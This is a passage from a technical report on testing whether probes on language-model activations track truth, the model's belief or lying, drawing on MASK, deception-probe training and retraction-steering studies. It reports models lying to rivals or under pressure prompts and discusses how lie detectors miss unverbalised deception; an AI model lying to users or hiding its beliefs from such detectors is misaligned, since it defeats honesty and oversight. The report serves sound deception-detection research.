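A second experiment by Jayabahu shows how the same ambiguity can distort comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, keeping the model's weights fixed. One probe was fitted on ally trials under a reference wording and kept frozen for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe for each of those 14 wordings on its own ally trials.

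On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs against truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so those trials gave no reason to prefer either probe. But on the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals on about 80% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, so differences in lying rates don't explain the spread in probe scores. A researcher who fits a new probe for every prompt or stage of training could easily mistake such a gap in scores for a change in what the model represents.

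Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on rival and ally trials with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new game reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Choosing the training data

If truth and belief labels agree on every training item, the name "truth probe" or "belief probe" describes only what the tester intended to measure. A few disagreements may not help much. In the example with 1,000 statements, a probe that follows belief perfectly would match 96% of the truth labels, so training on those labels penalizes it only slightly for following belief.

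Researchers sometimes deliberately choose data on which the two labels always agree. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked models to judge whether programs were correct. They trained one probe only on programs the model had judged correctly, so the model's verdict always matched the program's actual correctness, and used the probe's confidence to estimate whether a verdict could be trusted. They trained a separate probe on all the programs to predict whether the code worked. Anyone who used the first probe to predict whether code worked couldn't tell from its training data whether it followed the code's correctness or the model's opinion.

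A common way of training deception probes has a similar problem. Researchers instruct the model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half, then use the instruction as the label. In trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, Jayabahu calculates how often this label matches actual lying:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

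In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. Labels based on the instruction therefore matched labels based on whether the model lied in ½ × (0.882 + 0.688), or 78.5%, of the examples. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so the two sets of labels were identical and the data couldn't distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction.

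The obvious fix is to add both kinds of disagreement item to the training data. If a probe were trained on those items alone, however, the truth label would always be the opposite of the belief label, so the probe could fit the truth labels by reading the model's beliefs and reversing them. Ashuach and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by training on the full dataset and using the disagreement set only for testing.

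Truth and belief may remain correlated even when they disagree on many answers. In Lu's math data for Qwen2.5-7B, they disagreed on 41% of the answers, but the model endorsed 93% of its right answers and only 75% of its wrong ones. A simple comparison of right and wrong answers therefore partly reflects the difference between endorsed and rejected answers. To remove this overlap, Lu compared right and wrong answers separately among those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaged the two differences.

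The resulting probes still failed to transfer between subjects. On conflicting answers, they scored between 0.167 and 0.441 against correctness in all eight tests, while the corresponding probes for the model's judgment scored between 0.572 and 0.928 against that judgment. Better-balanced data didn't produce a general truth probe here, whereas adding rival trials was enough to recover the bit in Jayabahu's game. One likely reason for the difference is that the game's prompt contained the truth. A model that is confidently wrong about a math problem may not encode the correct verdict at all, and then no training data would produce a probe that could detect it.

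Truth and belief can also both coincide with a third property, such as whether an answer follows the instructions or how likely the model is to give it. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which following an instruction conflicts with being correct. For instance, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Another test uses earlier examples that reward wrong answers, making a false answer more likely than a true one. Each of the eight existing probes they evaluated failed at least one of their three such tests. In the two tests described here, the model presumably knows the right answer, so truth and belief agree and even perfect belief labels wouldn't have exposed the problem.

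## Establishing what the model believes

Scoring the disagreement set requires a belief label for every statement. No reference work lists what a model believes, so the tester has to infer each label, mainly from how the model answers when nothing in the prompt favors a particular answer.

### A procedure for default beliefs

For a statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a tester can establish the default belief in five steps:

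1. Open a new conversation with an ordinary instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and ask whether the statement is true.
2. Repeat the question several times with random sampling switched on, so that the answers can vary.
3. Reword the question, and also ask about the negation, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia".
4. In separate conversations, ask questions that depend on the belief without stating it, such as which city to fly to for a tour of Australia's parliament.
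5. Apply a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the answers into "believes", "disbelieves" or "no stable belief".

Repetition exposes guesses. The negation exposes a model that tends to answer "yes" to everything, because it accepts both the statement and its opposite. The related questions test whether the supposed belief also affects the model's other answers. They need separate conversations because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and it may simply stay consistent with them.

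A stricter rule in the last step excludes more random answers but also discards more real beliefs. A model that answers yes-no questions at random gives the same verdict three times in a row 25% of the time, and ten times in a row only 0.2% of the time. But a model that reaches one verdict 95% of the time is unanimous over ten answers only 60% of the time, so requiring unanimity discards many fairly firm beliefs. Accepting nine matching answers out of ten keeps 91% of these beliefs and lets through about 2% of the questions the model answers at random.

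These figures are calculated as if the answers were independent. A quirk in a prompt's wording can affect every answer to it, so it is better to spread ten answers over several wordings than to sample one prompt ten times.

The procedure finds only the default belief, since answers given in the middle of a lie are unreliable.

### How MASK separates beliefs from statements

*The MASK Benchmark* uses a version of this procedure to detect lies. Each of its 1,500 examples centers on a proposition with a value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to answer falsely. The researchers separately ask the model about the same proposition three times under the ordinary assistant instruction. For yes-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details.

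Another model reads the answers and records which value, if any, each one commits to. Hedges such as "some people say" don't count as a commitment. A program then marks the model as lying if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief differs from the correct value. A model that is sincerely wrong about the poverty rate is therefore honest but inaccurate, and its false belief stays in the data.

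If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count a lie. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, so they look more honest partly because they have fewer beliefs to contradict. When the researchers excluded the "no belief" items, larger models still tended to lie more, but the tendency was weaker. Anyone who compares models this way should report how many of these items each model had.

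To check the automated labels, the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers with the pressure removed. Where the automated label was clearly "honest" or "lie", its response matched the label in 83.6% of cases.

One category of examples has no neutral questions because the relevant facts appear only in the prompt, so the prompt also supplies the belief label. Smith and colleagues base their main objection to MASK on this category. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure.

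Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's rules count the reply as a lie because it contradicts the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario, and they compare the model to an actor or novelist whose audience knows the words are fiction.

To test this, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet each system prompt in real use. All the models except Gemma judged most categories of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. The question encourages doubt about the prompts, so the result doesn't show whether a model would treat them as implausible without being asked. But a less leading question gave a similar result. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the prompt writer's job, it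 often named AI safety or machine-learning research for MASK and rarely did so for the real prompts.

If the model treats the pressure prompt as fiction, the neutral questions still establish its default belief about a public fact such as the poverty rate, but its false statement may not have been a lie. For facts that exist only in the prompt, the belief label itself is doubtful, so a tester should drop those items or find other evidence that the model accepted the scenario.

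### Behavior, internals and instillation

Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence for a belief into three kinds and don't claim that any of them is sufficient alone.

Behavioral evidence consists of the model's outputs and actions, including its answers to neutral questions and any chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. The main weakness of this evidence is that a belief the model shows in one context may be absent in the context where it makes the false statement.

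Eliciting a belief can also change it. Testers sometimes write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Cooney and colleagues consider an opening such as "The answer is" fairly safe, but an opening that contains part of the answer may create the belief it was supposed to reveal. Further training to make a model reveal information it withholds carries the same risk if the training data contain that information.

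Smith and colleagues add that conversation is a poor source of behavioral evidence. If someone says the ice on a lake is safe but walks the long way around, the action reveals the belief. When a chatbot contradicts itself, observers have only two statements, and neither is obviously the sincere one. Inferring a belief from an action also requires some idea of what the agent wants. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but they know much less about what a language model wants, if anything. Models that run code or use other tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can conflict with their words.

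Internal evidence comes from the model's activations. Some tools break activations down into features that people can interpret, and others train a model to describe another model's activations in words. In principle, these tools could find a belief that never shows in behavior, but Cooney and colleagues note that it is hard to get evidence that is reliable and general enough. Labels from these tools are especially risky for testing a probe, because the tool and the probe read the same activations and may make the same mistakes.

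Instillation evidence comes from how the model acquired the belief. The prompt may have stated the fact, the fact may be so widely known that the training text must have included it, or researchers may have fine-tuned the model to accept it. But exposure doesn't guarantee acceptance, particularly when a claim is implausible. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that testers have to check a fine-tuned belief with the same questions they use for any other belief.

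For ordinary facts, evidence from a model's training data is easy to combine with evidence from its answers. A model has almost certainly been trained on text stating that Paris is the capital of France, and it gives that answer however the question is worded. There is much less evidence of what a model believes when it is hiding something.

### Why verified beliefs are the easier cases

A test can only include lies that some method has already identified, which can inflate a probe's detection rate. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals the contrary belief in 60 of them. A probe detects 48 of those 60 but only 16 of the other 40. A tester who relies on the written reasoning reports a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate is 64%. The tester can't correct the figure, because nothing identifies the other 40 as lies.

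Counting those 40 as honest would make things worse, because the probe's 16 correct detections among them would become false alarms. Smith and colleagues warn about this problem when testers take labels from the chain of thought alone. They add that such a test can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that detects only the deception a model has put into words.

Cooney and colleagues instead remove any response whose reasoning doesn't clearly show the model's belief. This keeps the false labels out, but the remaining cases are still those where the belief is easier to see. They acknowledge that this filtering probably helped their best detector, which read the same reasoning.

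Verifying the belief with evidence that the probe doesn't use reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that making a belief detectable by one method also makes it easier to detect by others. If so, the verified cases would still be easier even for a probe that doesn't use the written reasoning. They call for research on how large this effect is.

The problem is smaller for sincere misconceptions. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital has no reason to hide it, so neutral questions should reveal the belief. But a strict stability rule still selects the model's firmest beliefs, which are probably also the easiest for a probe to read, so the probe's score on them may not hold for weaker beliefs.

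### Statements the model has no belief about

A model can also believe neither a statement nor its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label a statement "neither" when both it and its negation fall below the required probability. Suppose that probability is 0.8, and the model assigns 0.6 to "Bissau is in Congo" and 0.4 to its negation. The statement is "neither", but a forced yes-no question would probably record it as a belief.

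For their "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns. They measured how often each short run of letters follows another in real names, then used those frequencies to generate new ones. Of 500 invented city names, 310 remained after a check against a geographical database. They then used a web search to remove names within a letter or two of a real city, which left 219. One resulting statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

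They mixed these with statements about real things to make three datasets, with 7,252 statements about where cities are, 6,903 about what drugs treat and 8,500 about what words mean. Each dataset includes negated statements. They tested several kinds of probe on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave standard true-false probes a way to abstain, by checking each score against the range that known true and known false statements usually receive. The probes still often classified statements about invented things as true or false with confidence.

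Probes did better when their training data included "neither" as a third label. The most successful was the researchers' own method, sAwMIL, which trains three classifiers, one for each label against the other two, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It also uses every token in the statement instead of only the last one. Of the methods the researchers compared, it transferred best to datasets it wasn't trained on.

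Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests a low truth score doesn't mean the same as a high falsehood score. Shifting a model's activations along the "true" direction also changed the probability of correct continuations relative to random ones. This effect was nearly three times as large as with a difference-in-means direction, although one older probe came close to matching it.

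Asking the models directly had a different problem. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad presented each statement as a multiple-choice question, models tended to overuse one option. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. A tester who asked only one such question could mistake this bias for disbelief. Asking about the statement's negation as well would reveal the bias, because the model would answer "false" to both.

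The invented names represent an extreme kind of ignorance, and a probe could learn to recognize unfamiliar strings of letters rather than missing beliefs. A real town that appears twice in the training data, but whose country the model hasn't learned, is a harder case and probably a more common one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know.

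A test of belief should exclude these items from the AUROC, which compares only two groups, but they are worth scoring separately. If a probe gives the statement about Staakess a score of 0.9, the same score on another statement is weak evidence that the model believes it.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

A model's answers can also understate what it encodes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and computing K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, so the two can be compared.

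One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate each answer was higher for the correct answer in three of the eight pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was right, the probability it gave to "correct" ranked five pairs correctly. A probe ranked all eight correctly.

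Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on three models with about 1,700 questions each, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

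Labeling beliefs from generated answers would mark such an item as a false belief or as no belief. Asking the model to judge a stated answer recovers some of this knowledge, and it did better than the generation probabilities in every comparison. That is a reason to ask the model "Is this true?" about each statement instead of asking an open question.

The remaining gap is harder to use for correcting belief labels. It comes from a probe trained on truth labels, so testing a similar probe against the corrected labels would be circular. The gap still affects how to interpret the results, because when a probe's output matches the truth but the model's consistent answers don't, the probe may have detected information that the answers don't express.

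Gekhman and colleagues also took care to control what their probe learned. If researchers train a probe on the answers a model gives, most of the right answers come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe could then do well by detecting whether the model knows the subject, without judging the particular answer. Inventing wrong answers creates another risk, because the model may assign them such low probability that the probe learns to measure likelihood rather than correctness.

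Their alternative, "knowledge-aware probing", uses questions that the model answers correctly when it picks the most likely token at each step. That answer becomes the positive example. For the negative example, they sample more random answers to the same question and choose a wrong one. The training set had 2,000 of these questions. They assume that one correct answer means the model knows the fact, which is reasonable here because they chose relations that are hard to guess. They did not test whether the other ways of choosing training data give worse probes.

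Knowledge-aware training makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the truth and belief labels agree on nearly every training item.

### Relabeling or removing the model's mistakes

When a model consistently gets a statement wrong, the tester can relabel the item or remove it.

| Neutral answers | If the tester filters | If the tester relabels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | Keep | Keep, with identical truth and belief labels |
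| Consistently wrong | Remove | Keep, with opposite truth and belief labels |
| Inconsistent | Remove | Set aside as "no stable belief" |

Many lie-detection datasets leave out questions that the model gets wrong. For their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. MASK instead compares each statement with the model's belief, even when that belief is wrong, so it keeps questions on which the model is mistaken.

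In the earlier example of 1,000 statements with 40 disagreements, relabeling keeps all 40. Filtering removes them, and the two labels are identical on the remaining 960 statements, so no analysis of the scores can show which label the probe follows.

Filtering is still useful because it stops a tester from counting honest mistakes as lies. A correct answer to an open trivia question is good evidence that the model knows the answer, but the evidence is much weaker for a true-false question, since a model that knows nothing can pass a single check half the time by guessing.

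A filtered test contains no sincere mistakes, so a lie detector that wrongly flags them looks as good as one that tracks what the model believes.

A single wrong answer may be a guess, so the tester should relabel an item and move it into the disagreement set only if the model gives the wrong verdict consistently. Even with that rule, some belief labels will be wrong. These errors collect in the disagreement set, where they do the most damage because only those items can show whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's belief.

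### Label errors in the disagreement set

Suppose the belief labels for the 1,000 statements are wrong 5% of the time, independently of everything else. Of the 40 statements on which truth and belief disagree, 38 get the correct belief label and are measured as disagreements. Of the 960 on which they agree, 48 get the wrong belief label and are also measured as disagreements. The measured set therefore has 86 statements, more than half of which are there only because of labeling errors.

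If *d* is the real share of disagreements and *e* is the error rate, then:

spurious share = (1 − *d*)*e* / [(1 − *d*)*e* + *d*(1 − *e*)]

| Error rate in belief labels | Real disagreements | Spurious disagreements | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 48 | 56% |
| 1% | 39.6 | 9.6 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 39.8 | 4.8 | 11% |

These errors can reverse the conclusion. On a spurious item, the model's actual belief matches the truth and the recorded belief label is wrong. A probe that follows belief perfectly will therefore match the recorded belief label on the 38 real items and the truth label on the 48 spurious ones. It scores 38/86, or 44%, against the recorded belief labels, so it appears to follow truth slightly more often than belief. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same probe scores 89%.

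An error rate of 5% may be too low an estimate for an automated procedure. MASK's result differed from the hand labels on 13.6% of the examples checked. That figure also includes mistakes in reading the statements made under pressure, so it doesn't directly measure the error rate of belief labels, but it gives little reason to assume a rate below 1%.

The easiest remedy is to check the 86 flagged items again. If the second check also has an independent error rate of 5%, about 36 real disagreements and 2.4 spurious ones will remain flagged, so about 6% will be spurious. Independence is difficult to achieve because an ambiguous statement can cause the same error twice when the prompt and judge are the same. The second check should therefore use different wording and a different judge. With only 86 items, a person can also read every answer.

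The tester can also start with statements that the model is more likely to get wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 statements were real disagreements, a 5% error rate would give 285 real disagreements and 35 spurious ones. About 11% would then be spurious, the same share as if the tester cut the error rate to 0.5% in the original set.

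## Building test cases from misconceptions and the model's own mistakes

Testers find statements that a model is likely to get wrong mainly in lists of common misconceptions and in the model's own wrong answers to ordinary questions. The tester has to check each statement before adding it to the disagreement set, because the model may reject a popular myth, and a wrong answer may be a guess or a slip.

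### Steps and controls

1. Collect candidate falsehoods, each with the truth it displaces, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia".
2. Establish the model's default belief about every statement.
3. Keep the falsehoods that the model endorses consistently.
4. For each one, find a falsehood that is about as plausible but that the model consistently rejects.
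5. Add truths that the model doubts, meaning that it consistently marks them as false.

Repeating one question isn't enough for the second step. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) shows that a model that answers a factual question the same way every time can still change its answer under mild interference from the context. It proposes checking whether the model also answers related questions coherently.

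The rejected falsehoods in step 4 help distinguish belief from plausibility. If a probe gives the Sydney statement a score of 0.9, it may be reading the model's belief or responding to a famous city next to the name of its country. "Toronto is the capital of Canada" contains the same kind of error. If the model rejects that statement and the probe still scores it at 0.9, the probe is probably reading plausibility. A score of 0.1 would be evidence that the probe is reading belief.

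Matching by type of error, as in this pair, is the easiest method. A stricter one is to match the probability that a language model assigns to each sentence. However, a model that believes Sydney is the capital probably assigns a higher probability to the sentence saying so, so matching on its own probabilities tends to discard its firmest beliefs. Taking the probabilities from a different model avoids some of this loss, unless that model shares the misconception.

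A model's own mistakes probably cluster in obscure subjects, so a probe could separate them from well-known falsehoods by detecting how obscure the subject is. The falsehoods the model rejects should therefore come from the same subjects as the ones it endorses.

The doubted truths in step 5 give the disagreement set the second class that an AUROC needs. Negating a misconception is an easy way to produce a doubted truth ("Sydney is not the capital of Australia"), but some probes fail on negated statements, so a low score might reflect the negation rather than the model's belief. The displaced truth about Canberra is safer, as long as the model rejects it.

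### True, widely believed, and believed by this model

A misconception can be labeled by whether many people believe it, as well as by whether it is true and whether the model believes it. Language models learn from what people write, so a probe could track popular opinion. The table shows values the three labels might take for an invented model.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Believed by this model |
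|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | yes |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | no | yes | no |
| BMW makes the Volvo B58 | no | no | yes |
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes |

A probe that follows popular opinion gives the same scores on the first and last rows as one that follows the model's belief. Only the middle rows distinguish the two probes. The Toronto row contains a human misconception that the model doesn't share, and the Volvo row contains the model's own mistake about a bus that few people have an opinion on.

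A tester who labels every item in a list of human misconceptions "believed" would mislabel the Toronto row and miss the Volvo row. The first error is more damaging because it puts falsehoods the model rejects into the disagreement set, where they make a belief probe look like a truth probe.

### TruthfulQA as a source of candidates

TruthfulQA, the question set that Cho and colleagues used, is an obvious source of human misconceptions, but a model may hold only some of them. In their tests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered 56% of 617 TruthfulQA questions wrongly and avoided the error on the other 44%, even though the questions were written to provoke errors. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and probably miss fewer, which would leave a tester with fewer usable items.

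A wrong answer to one of these questions doesn't show that the model believes it either. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2-7B's own estimate that an answer was true with the dataset's labels. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, but 0.48 and 0.64 in two comparisons on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's confidence in wrong answers. But a model that accepted every misconception and rejected every correction would score close to 0. A figure around 0.5 suggests that the model accepts some misconceptions, rejects others and has no clear view on the rest.

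The truth labels also need checking. The dataset dates from 2021, and some of its answers can change from year to year, such as which countries have longer working hours than Mexico. Other questions have no settled factual answer. One is whether the model is conscious, yet the dataset marks one reply as true. Another is about a controversial belief that the model holds, and the accepted reply is to decline to comment, which is neither true nor false. A tester should drop questions like these and look up the remaining answers again.

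The questions and reference answers have also been public for years, so they may be in a newer model's training data. A model that has learned these answers will have fewer of the listed misconceptions, and a probe may respond to the answers' familiar wording. Cho and colleagues compared 200 generated answers with the reference answers and found no exact matches and 13 partial ones. This is some evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model could have learned which answer is preferred without being able to recite it.

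To address the first risk, the tester has to rerun the belief procedure for every model, because a disagreement set built for one model doesn't carry over to another. Rewording the misconceptions as plain statements reduces the second risk.

### How often a wrong answer reflects a false belief

The model's own mistakes avoid the problem of human lists, but many of them aren't false beliefs. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, where a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The clues are that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Their explanation is that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data and outweighs the clue that excludes him. If so, the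 model can make this mistake without believing anything false about either musician.

To sort such cases, Tong and colleagues started from questions that a model had answered wrongly and collected two further pieces of evidence. They tested the underlying knowledge separately, and they sampled six new answers to the original question. For trivia, the knowledge test removed the accompanying passage and compared how likely the model found the right answer and a wrong one. They converted the difference, *m*, into a number between 0 and 1:

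p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

At 0.5 the model has no preference. Their rules for trivia were:

- **Wrong knowledge:** *p* is below 0.25, so the model scores the wrong answer more than three times as high as the right one.
- **Knowledge deficit:** *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75.
- **Context distraction:** *p* is above 0.75, yet at least five of the six new answers are wrong.
- **Unstable inference:** *p* is above 0.75, and two to four of the new answers are wrong.

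The few remaining cases stayed unclassified. The other question sets needed different knowledge tests. For GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model received only the arithmetic. For DROP, which tests reading comprehension, it received one or two relevant sentences instead of the whole passage. In both, "wrong knowledge" meant giving the same wrong answer in at least five of six attempts. For ScientistQA, where the model chooses between two scientists, the test used yes-no questions about each scientist.

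| Question set | Wrong answers studied | Wrong knowledge | Knowledge deficit | Context distraction | Unstable inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 500 | 47.6% | 37.4% | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| DROP | 500 | 8.6% | 24.0% | 57.0% | 9.8% |
| GSM8K | 471 | 7.2% | 21.0% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| ScientistQA | 1,334 | 5.4% | 43.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |

Only the wrong-knowledge items are candidates for a disagreement set based on default belief. In a knowledge deficit, the model has no stable belief. In distraction, the model's default belief is probably correct, so the truth and belief labels agree even though the answer is wrong.

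These are shares of wrong answers only, and Tong and colleagues caution against comparing them closely across question sets because the knowledge tests differ. The trivia figure may also be too high, since it rests on one comparison between a right and a wrong answer, and some of the trivia items would probably fail a check with several wordings. Consistently repeating an arithmetic error is also rather different from holding a false belief about the world.

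The figures still help with planning. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. At the TriviaQA rate, about 9.5% of all questions would reveal stable wrong knowledge, so a tester would need roughly 1,050 questions to collect 100 misconceptions. At the ScientistQA rate, the tester would need about 9,300. Simple factual questions are a much better source of misconceptions than questions that require the model to combine clues.

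### Wrong answers that a model can recognize as wrong

The distracted answers also raise the question of whether a model believes an answer that conflicts with its own knowledge at the moment it gives that answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, built a dataset of such answers to study *retraction*, in which a model immediately admits an error without being asked.

They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asks for the child of a celebrity's lesser-known parent. They sampled answers from each model, then asked it separate verification questions. If the model named Hillary Clinton, for instance, they asked for her birthplace and profession. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted the original question,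 which showed that it had the knowledge to reject its answer. They kept a right answer only if the model also got the verification questions right. They added correct answers from the reference data because the models gave too few.

Yang and Jia then placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to the profession questions and 15% of those to the celebrity questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B retracted between 1.5% and 13% of theirs. Across the models, 77% to 99% of retractions applied to wrong answers. Another model classified the replies as retractions or not, and its labels matched a human check on 77 of 80 examples.

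The rates may be low because the models register that an answer is wrong but don't say so, the sort of conclusion Liu and colleagues had questioned in 2023. Or the models may take the answer to be right while giving it. To decide between these explanations, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe at each layer on other data, using 800 examples from each of three question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. Half of the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo had written the incorrect ones. Each probe read the activations just after the answer, and their training involved no retractions.

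They then computed two AUROCs for every layer. One measured how well the probe's score separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well a low score predicted retraction. The probe was poor at the first task and clearly better at the second, and this advantage appeared in the middle layers. The pattern held for the other two models and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The model's uncertainty about its answer predicted retraction much less well than the probe's score did.

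Yang and Jia then ran a causal test using steering. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the same outside data and added or subtracted it at the last token of each new answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

| Model and questions | No steering | Steered towards "incorrect" | Steered towards "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, professions | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
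| Llama3.1-8B, celebrities | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professions | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, celebrities | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Olmo2-7B, professions | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| Olmo2-7B, celebrities | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0.0% |

Steering didn't make the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reported figures imply that Llama, when steered towards "incorrect", also withdrew about 87% of its right answers to the profession questions. We would expect this in a test of belief, because a model that comes to believe its answer is wrong should take it back even if the answer is right.

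Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. Steering towards "correct" made it more likely to stop there, while steering the other way made it more likely to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the error.

Yang and Jia also tried the method on 188 math problems that Llama had got wrong, applying the steering near the first mistake. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for steering towards "correct", so nearly half of the improvement may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

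### Momentary belief or poor transfer

Yang and Jia conclude that the probe reads the model's momentary belief about its answer, which this report calls in-context belief, and that this belief can conflict with what the model knows. They selected data on which truth and default belief agree, because the model can confirm each right answer and has the facts to reject each wrong one. A probe that followed either label should have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Their probe separated them poorly but tracked what the model did next.

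The rival explanation is that a probe trained on trivia with GPT-4-turbo's wrong answers works badly on the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues show how misleading this kind of failure can be. Their probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, which looks like a tendency to rate wrong answers higher. But probes refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the information was present, in a direction almost at right angles to the first one.

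Yang and Jia report similar evidence in their appendix, where they trained a second probe on Llama's right and wrong answers to the profession questions. It identified correctness with 82% accuracy on the same kind of question, so the activations contained information separating right answers from wrong ones that the first probe missed. This doesn't refute the belief account, because a model could encode the relevant facts without applying them to its answer. The second probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. If its right answers included those added from reference data, it could have partly learned to distinguish them from answers the model had produced itself. But the result does show that a probe's failure to detect an error isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't represent the error.

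Poor transfer doesn't explain the rest of the evidence well. A probe that had broken down would produce noise, and noise wouldn't predict retraction or turn it on and off in three models. The fine-tuning results also count against poor transfer. After Yang and Jia trained the models to say whether each answer was correct, the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, without being retrained. If the probes didn't work on this kind of question, changing the model should not have helped so much. However, they may have been picking up the verdict the fine-tuned model was about to give.

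A narrower version of the rival account remains possible, in which the probe transfers because it detects something close to belief, such as a readiness to stand by the answer or to stop writing. A small experiment in the paper makes this hard to dismiss. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after Llama's answers to the profession questions, so that it couldn't stop there, it retracted 57% of the wrong answers instead of 26%. The probe reads the answer before the "is" appears, so its score was the same in both conditions. Llama would thus have rejected many of the wrong answers it let stand if it had kept writing. This makes retraction a noisy label for belief, and a missing retraction is weak evidence that the model believed its answer.

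The probe seems to follow something closer to in-context belief than to truth, but the study doesn't establish that it is belief. Two additions would improve the test. The first is to run the same probe on plain statements of the same facts, such as "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City", outside any answer. If the probe ranks those correctly and fails only on the model's answers, unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the failures. The second is to ask the model, immediately after its answer and in the same conversation, whether the answer is right. The question may prompt the model to reconsider, but it would provide a belief label for every item, including those where the model said nothing more after answering.

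## Building test cases with misleading context

Misleading text in the prompt can make a model's belief differ from the truth, so a tester doesn't have to find statements the model already gets wrong. Suppose a model consistently answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The tester can show it a fake news report that parliament has moved the capital to Melbourne, then run the probe on "Melbourne is the capital of Australia". As a control, the tester can run the probe on the same statement without the report.

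A forged report can change what the model takes to be true, so there are three candidate labels: the truth, the model's default belief, and its belief after reading the report. If all the reports are forged, the first two labels usually agree. The tester can separate all three by adding genuine reports of changes that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the appointment of a new prime minister.

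| Claim | Truth | Default belief | In-context belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a forged report that the model accepts | false | false | true |
| From a genuine recent report that the model accepts | true | false | true |
| From a forged report that the model rejects | false | false | false |

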